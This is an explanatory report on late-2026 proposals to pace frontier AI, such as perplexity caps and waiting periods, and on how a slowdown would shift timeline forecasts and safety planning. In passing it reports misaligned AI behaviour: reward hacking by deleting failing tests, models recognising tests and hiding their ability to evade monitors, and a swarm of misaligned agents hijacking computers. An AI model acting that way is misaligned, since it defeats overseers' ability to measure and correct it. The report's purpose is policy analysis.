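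Independent testers could help without revealing trade secrets. Notes on Epoch AI and its index record that both Epoch AI and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. A company could give such testers every frontier model at the same stage of training, including models it might never release, and let them date the results and publish them after a fixed delay. The testers would need to choose the test conditions themselves and confirm that they had received every model. If scores kept rising during a gap in releases, the public would eventually learn that the company had held models back. If scores had stopped rising, safety concerns would no longer be enough to explain the gap.

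## Proposals to slow development on purpose

OpenAI's pauses slowed one company for a few weeks. By the end of November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down, and the most specific proposal was a limit on pretraining loss. Such a limit would probably slow frontier progress by at most about half, and only until a developer outside the agreement took the lead.

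### The perplexity limit

Pachocki wanted OpenAI's loss curve, which he published on 22 November, to become the basis for a common limit. Developers would agree on a value, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Then they would set the next limit. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

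Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, not far below the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model. He doesn't know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. Before anyone uses models this strong, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

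A practical advantage of a loss limit is that developers would know before starting an expensive run whether it was likely to break the limit, because they can predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a power company's network, and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would cover about a quarter of the remaining distance. If it were 0.30, the same step would cover only 7%. Pachocki acknowledged both difficulties, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen, Lifland and Westover aren't very worried by either difficulty, because both concern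 when to slow down, and they think developers should already be doing so.

The milestone for resuming may be a bigger problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Companies might then have to choose between waiting much longer than they had agreed to and resuming on weak evidence.

### The wider calls for pacing

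On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) can become. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people became more capable.

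Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for slower progress. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

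Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and speed limits, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so he thinks they would need government support.

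*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human work. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

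Neither step changes the trend much at today's pace. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on ECI, and the company loses them only once. The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, but if a company finishes one every 13 weeks and each makes research 20% faster than the last, using the old model for two of those weeks reduces its research output by less than 3%. The wait would matter far more if development sped up, so the rule mainly limits runaway growth. If AI could build a better successor in two weeks, a two-week wait would halve the pace, and however fast the AI worked, there could be no more than 26 generations a year.

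### Putting companies on the same scale

OpenAI and Anthropic can't simply adopt the same loss limit. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, so a lower limit of 0.70 applied to both companies' published figures would have ruled out every Claude model ever made. Each company tests on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces, which lowers the average loss per piece.

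A simple solution to the tokenizer problem is to divide a model's total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. If two models each have a total error of 72 on the same 400-character file, both score 0.18, even if their tokenizers split it differently. Defenders of Pachocki's proposal replied to Davidmanheim's point almost immediately that this adjustment wouldn't be hard.

The companies would also need to use the same collection of test text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could compile one fairly easily. It would have to stay secret, since a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Testers would also need access to each company's base models.

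Even a shared test could favour some models over others. Toby Ord objects that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent models have trained on more heavily. But Ivanov's study of open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that losses on code, web pages and a third mixture of texts rose and fell closely together. Results on single datasets agreed less well, so a shared test should combine several.

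### Making the score worse on purpose

Companies normally want good test scores, but a limit on those scores would give them a reason to want bad ones. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, and it would satisfy any limit based on perplexity.

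An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could do something less obvious. Suppose it trained a model with a loss of 0.68 to reserve 5% of its probability for a meaningless symbol at every step. The correct token would then get only 95% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to the loss. The model's loss would rise to 0.73, making it look about four months less advanced than it was, at OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement. A little more training could remove this behavior before release.

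Auditors could use the same method to catch the company. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly train the model to bring out hidden abilities. Auditing works less well when a company has a legitimate reason for its choice. For example, a model trained to predict several tokens at once might score worse on ordinary prediction. Auditors would then have to decide whether the company was cheating or just using a new technique.

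Companies could manipulate other measures too, for example by training a model to do badly on capability tests. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a base model is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from trying. The possibility of cheating is a good reason to require outside auditors, but neither of OpenAI's November essays does.

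### More reinforcement learning instead

Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by putting more effort into RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". In RL, a model learns whatever earns a high score. If a coding task gives full marks to a program that deletes the tests it fails, the model learns to delete tests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, says that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with scoring rules. The company has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

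A cap could also stop the wrong models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a cap set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter AI without breaking the cap. They conclude that the cap is incomplete but still worth having, because once companies had accepted one real limit, it could be extended to later stages of training.

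This is a good answer to the complaint that a cap would do too little, but Kaplan worries that it could do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 7 points a year from pretraining and 7 from RL, and that each pretraining point adds 1 unit of risk while each RL point adds 3. The company then adds 28 units of risk a year. If a cap removed the pretraining gains and the company raised its RL gains to 10 points, progress would slow from 14 points a year to 10, but the added risk would rise to 30 units. If RL gains stayed at 7 points, the added risk would fall to 21. The cap's value therefore depends on how much extra RL companies could do and how much riskier RL is than pretraining. That difference in risk would be very hard to measure.

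### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov's study, posted on 30 November, provides an estimate of how fast models would improve if pretraining stood still. He used open-weight models because he could run them himself and measure their losses. The 19 reasoning models in his sample came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He measured the loss of each base model on text that was too recent for any of them to have trained on, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted the formula

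ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date.

Here b is the effect of a better base model, and c is the yearly gain among models whose base models are equally good. The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), and the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

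A cap would hold the loss constant, leaving only the yearly gain c. If the same proportion applied to the whole frontier, its gain would fall from 14 points a year to about 7.3 (range 4.9 to 10.5). Ivanov says a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The developers in his data could also work on pretraining, whereas companies under a cap would probably move people and chips to RL and longer reasoning, and so improve at more than 52% of the uncapped rate.

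Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and some of their history suggests that a cap would slow them less. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained about 10 points on the company's own index with almost no change in loss, so a cap at that level would hardly have slowed them. However, companies were expanding RL from a very low base at the time, which they can't do again.

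A cap could also slow progress more than the estimate implies. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the gains that Ivanov attributes to post-training may have come from better pretraining at other companies. His formula also treats pretraining and post-training progress as independent. If RL works better on a stronger base model, its gains would shrink the longer the cap lasted.

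Half speed is a reasonable central guess, though the true figure could easily be well above or below it. Even if the cap worked as intended, outsiders would need about a year of new releases to have a 50% chance of detecting that progress had halved.

### What else companies could limit

Kaplan would track three things in addition to pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability would include the gains from RL that pretraining loss doesn't measure, and the other two are closer to the dangers that pacing is meant to prevent.

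Kaplan's measures are also harder to turn into a limit. A developer can't measure a finished model's capability before building it, and a model that recognises a test might hide its ability to evade monitors. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company near a limit of 2 could argue that it was above or below it. Loss is precise but only loosely related to danger, so it makes sense to use it together with Kaplan's measures, which are more relevant but less precise. Kaplan also thinks his measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

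Larsen and colleagues evaluated a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, which creates an overhang, so Larsen and colleagues would prefer an agreement that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

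Stein-Perlman would rather cap computation or make companies wait before using new models. A cap on the size of single training runs would miss many models, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A cap on all the computation a company uses for research would be harder to get around, because RL and experiments need chips too. But the company could move its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended, so this cap would also create an overhang.

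### Developers outside the agreement

Companies can't slow frontier AI development for long if a competitor overtakes them. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an interview in which Pachocki said that AI companies want to slow down, but that a company doing so alone would risk handing control of the technology's future to whoever didn't. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he called this "a hard coordination problem", especially between countries.

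Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how much time an incomplete agreement might gain. Suppose the leading companies accept a cap and slow from 14 points a year to 7.3, while an open-weight developer that starts 10 points behind continues at 13.3. It catches up after about 20 months. By then, the frontier has risen by 12 points instead of 23, a delay of nearly ten months at the old rate. After that, the outsider leads and the cap no longer slows the frontier. If the outsider had relied on learning from the leaders' models, it would slow down too and take longer to catch up. If it stole the training methods that the leaders had discovered but weren't using, it could catch up much sooner.

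A law could bind domestic companies that refused to join. It would also partly answer Karpf, who questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now wants legislation, and Pachocki called in September for both mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026).

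Limits are harder to enforce on foreign developers. To check a perplexity limit, inspectors would have to run the base model, which a developer could keep secret. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips whether or not China agrees to slow down.

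## How slower progress would move the forecasts

The time left until AI reaches some capability is the remaining progress divided by the rate of progress. Halving the rate doubles that time, so a slowdown delays long forecasts more than short ones. Progress at half the expected rate would add six months to a six-month forecast and ten years to a ten-year forecast.

### From a working week to a working year

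Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the danger begins at 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the recent rate in METR's data, or about 39 months at seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate.

These figures assume that the slower rate applies from the start. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for the first ten months and every 7.2 months after that, it would reach the target about ten months late instead of 20.

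A pause that stopped all progress for six months would delay the target by six months, however far away it was. The delay would be shorter if chips and unused methods accumulated during the pause. If half the usual progress accumulated this way, the company could apply it soon after resuming, and the pause would delay the target by only three months. The horizon would stay at 40 hours during the pause and then jump to about 71 hours.

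A small error in the estimated doubling time can move the forecast more than a short pause. If the doubling time is four months rather than 3.6, the 2,000-hour target is more than two months further away. That is longer than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model.

A slowdown also lengthens the time between later milestones, unlike a pause, which delays them all equally. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. This gives their adjusted dates of late 2027 for full coding automation and mid-2029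 for superintelligence, which widens the gap from a year to a year and a half. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

The choice of target can matter as much as the speed. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 39 months |
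| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

Someone who expects a slowdown but thinks automated coding only requires AI to manage one-month tasks should forecast an earlier date for it than someone who expects no slowdown but thinks it requires one-year tasks. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included a shorter doubling time and a reduction in the required task length from three years to one.

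Cotra doubts that very long horizons are a meaningful target for software, because people can split nearly any year-long project into shorter tasks and work on them in parallel. If AI managers could split projects this way, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, and 80 hours is only one doubling from 40. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A two-month horizon is about three doublings away, or 11 months at the faster rate.

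Requiring more reliability pushes the date back further. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 times its 80% horizon, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months.

Finally, the doubling time may itself change. If AI's help with research made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the 2,000-hour target would be 16 months away. If ideas got harder to find and each doubling took 10% longer than the last, it would be 26 months away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also argues that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move a date a lot.

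### How timeline models treat a slowdown

Forecasters build models because computing power, staff numbers and AI's help with research all change at once. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how these models developed. An early one by Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers would have it, counting better methods as extra computation. Its median forecast was 2050. Later models by Davidson and Epoch AI also accounted for AI automating research, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

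The AI Futures Project's model first forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, explains a simple version:

months left = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Here u is how many times faster AI makes coding today, U is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI doesn't help.

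Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, set a target of 20 times, and assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to the first half of 2030. It moves there too if the doubling time stays at five months but AI currently makes coding only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today can therefore affect the forecast as much as a possible halving of the pace of progress.

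The full model lets the growth rates of computing power and staff change over time, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect both to fall. Automation can make up for some or all of the slowdown. Since August the model has also simulated the leading company's training run, so it can estimate the effect of policies that cut the computation available for AI development.

The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions. With Brendan Halstead's assumptions, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so the Automated Coder took over eight years to arrive in more than a tenth of the runs. A run can be slow because AI masters most coding tasks early but takes much longer to master the last few. In some runs, it also takes more than five years to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

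Halstead adjusted the results in both directions. He cut the two probabilities to 60% and 80%, partly because companies might not trust AI agents enough to use their full technical ability. He also capped many of the longest later stages, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Eli Lifland expected a shortage of data to lengthen timelines a bit. The project's previous model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he now thought his own guess of 2030 looked more accurate, which gave him reason to distrust early model dates.

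METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and methods kept improving at the rates of February 2026, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development would be late 2032. Even with these assumptions, research output is 300 to 3,000 times larger by 2035 in most of its simulations.

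*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts much longer delays. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's theory, these rates must be proportional, so halving the growth in computing power would halve the growth in the horizon. As a partial test, the paper compares small and large models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with the same slope in both families. Under OpenAI's projected computing power, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

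Recent history fits this theory badly. On a logarithmic scale, growth in new AI computing capacity has roughly halved since 2023, yet the time horizon now doubles faster. The theory could still be right if the leading companies' own computing power grew much faster than chip sales, or if RL gave progress a temporary boost. But strict proportionality also means that the horizon would stop growing if computing power did, however good AI became at research. That assumption accounts for much of the seven-year delay, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it harder to accept.

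### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

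METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters took it to mean that AI progress had sped up to 1.7 times its historical rate. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, and the other versions had given even less.

They then calculated the date in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, without assuming that AI speeds up progress any further. Extending the speed-ups that researchers report for themselves gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027. They also reran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026,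 which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

Most of these methods use evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR overestimated the acceleration there, or how much of it came from AI, that error makes several of the dates too early. The filtered model is especially sensitive to such an error because it keeps only the few original runs that match METR's estimate.

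Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI's share is probably much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

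He also argues that the speed-ups researchers report are implausible. If AI made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a much smaller share, and Tadepalli converts their answers to a speed-up of about 1.3, which would accelerate overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, because the survey compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and because OpenAI may have gained less than Anthropic. Still, the difference between accelerating progress by a factor of 1.1 and by a factor of 1.7 is large enough to determine whether 2027 is a likely date.

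Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, and its report has no evidence on how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. If progress in other fields needs data that companies can only collect slowly, the second milestone could come years after the first.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, mostly by less. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes how the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Counting from November 2026 to the middle of each year, that cuts the wait from about 4.6 years to 1.6. The recent speedup alone can't easily justify a cut of nearly two thirds, since METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and only at one company. The new date presumably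 also allows for further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A slowdown would delay some of these forecasts much more than others. If the speed of progress halved in November 2026, the straight-line projection of research taste would move from July or September 2027 to between March and July 2028. METR's late-2032 forecast, about six years away, would move to late 2038. If the AI Futures Project's distances are right, even a severe slowdown would add no more than about ten months.

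None of the project's dates allows for companies deliberately slowing down. In its August update, the project specified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, because the forecasters thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. If companies slow down deliberately and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that won't show that the forecast was wrong.

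The project's members expect a much later date if governments follow their advice. In July they proposed a verified slowdown agreed between the United States, China and other major powers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen said development would then take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In their view, a political agreement could delay the date much more than a plausible chip shortage would.

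### How much past underestimates should count

Forecasters have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

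Some of the evidence comes from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July.

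The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. People who now predict a return to the old rate are making a similar bet, and they should be able to explain why it would succeed this time.

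But these misses aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate its math skills, programming skills and revenue all at once. A dozen wrong forecasts may therefore reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress since 2024.

Forecasters may also have corrected that mistake already. In the example of the working week and the working year, someone who used a compromise doubling time of 5.5 months would have forecast a wait of 31 months. Switching to 3.6 months shortens the wait to 20. If they then cut another third because past forecasts were a third too long, the wait would fall to 13 months, but they would have corrected for the same error twice. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

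Cotra's revision in March 2026 may have gone slightly too far. She raised her forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year from a median of 24 hours to a guess of more than 100 hours. She had good reason for a large increase, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. But if the longest horizon started at that model's 12 hours and followed the recent trend of doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 82 hours in ten months. Her new guess therefore required progress even faster than that trend, or a higher starting point than METR had measured.

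Some forecasts were close to correct, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%, against an actual 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The most aggressive forecasts were often too fast. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in its own *AI 2027*. In 2025, Redwood Research moved its forecast dates later for a similar reason.

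Forecasters of all kinds are also too sure of themselves. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. For AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. The same overconfidence appeared on every question. A forecaster who learns from this should widen their range in both directions, which makes both a date in 2027 and a date after 2035 more plausible.

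The record is therefore stronger evidence against expecting a slowdown only because progress has been too fast to last. It is much weaker evidence against forecasts that depend on something new, such as a credit crisis that cuts chip orders or an agreement that caps training. Neither happened during the 18 months covered by the forecasts Todd scored, so their accuracy can't show how much either would slow AI.

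## What slower progress would change for safety planning

Extra time helps safety work much more when the steps have to happen in order. Legislators have to pass a law before a regulator can write rules under it, and the regulator needs the rules before it can train inspectors. In basic research, each experiment depends on what the last one showed. A company that wants more tests or closer monitoring can often get them sooner by buying computation, hiring people or running more AI agents, but money does much less to speed up work that has to be done in sequence.

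Suppose a safeguard needs 12 months of research that must be done in sequence, then 24 team-months of testing that can be split among any number of teams. Two teams would finish after 24 months, and 24 teams after 13. If the danger it guards against is ten months away, no budget is large enough, because the research alone takes 12 months. If AI progressed at half the speed, the danger would be 20 months away, and three teams would finish just in time.

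In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord lists other work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD, training students or rising through a government department. He thinks a book takes about five years from the first plans to have a real effect. AI might speed up the writing, but readers still need time to read the book and act on it.

### Two current plans at half speed

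Kahn reports that OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision than today's agents need. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI is on schedule, anyone who wants a safeguard in place before then has 15 months from December 2026. If progress were half as fast, they would have 30 months, until June 2029.

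Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has recently shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

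One example is a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern using only that description. A closer match means the description carried more information about the pattern. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

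An 18-month project that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date. If AI progress ran at half speed from the project's start, that date would move to June 2029. The project would then finish a year early, and projects lasting up to 30 months would also finish in time.

Even at half speed, though, the team probably wouldn't return to its old programme, because Lindsey's reasons mostly concern existing models. Anthropic has to investigate misbehaviour now, and reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that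 Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, so the fast progress of 2026 can't be the whole explanation.

Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In the image model behind much of that evidence, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. He finds that at least 99% of them are after ordinary improvements to the design. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, AI agents could run many of the remaining experiments in parallel, and more money could speed up some basic interpretability work.

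Long projects can also be worth starting even if nobody expects to finish them in time. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to later AI researchers. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

The second plan is political. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should work towards common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.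 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so others will have to finish this work.

Even if countries met the deadline, they would still need time to set up oversight. Suppose they agreed on a text by November 2027, took six months to settle the testing methods, and needed another 12 months to hire and train inspectors. Oversight would then begin in May 2029, 14 months after OpenAI's target date but one month before the half-speed date. A larger budget could shorten the hiring but would do little to speed up the negotiations.

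The rules would also go out of date more slowly. If negotiators based them on the best models of November 2026, the frontier would be about 14 ECI points higher a year later at the usual pace, or about seven at half that pace. Guterres wants governance to evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself" (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Halving the pace of AI would do as much for that goal as doubling the pace of diplomacy, provided negotiators kept to their current pace.

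### When AI does the safety research

AI agents already do some safety research, and slower progress would make them improve more slowly too. In a hypothetical example, a human team does one unit of safety work a month. AI agents also start at one unit a month, and their output doubles every six months. The danger arrives after two doublings, or 12 months. At half speed, each doubling takes 12 months, so the danger arrives after 24 months.

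| | Work done by month 12 | Work done before the danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 38 units | 38 units (month 12) |
| Half speed | 29 units | 76 units (month 24) |

In the slower world, people and agents do less safety work by any given date. But each level of AI ability lasts twice as long, so they do twice as much work before the danger arrives, for a total of 76 units. A planner might expect more, because at full speed they would be doing five units a month by month 12, and twelve extra months at that rate would bring the total to 98.

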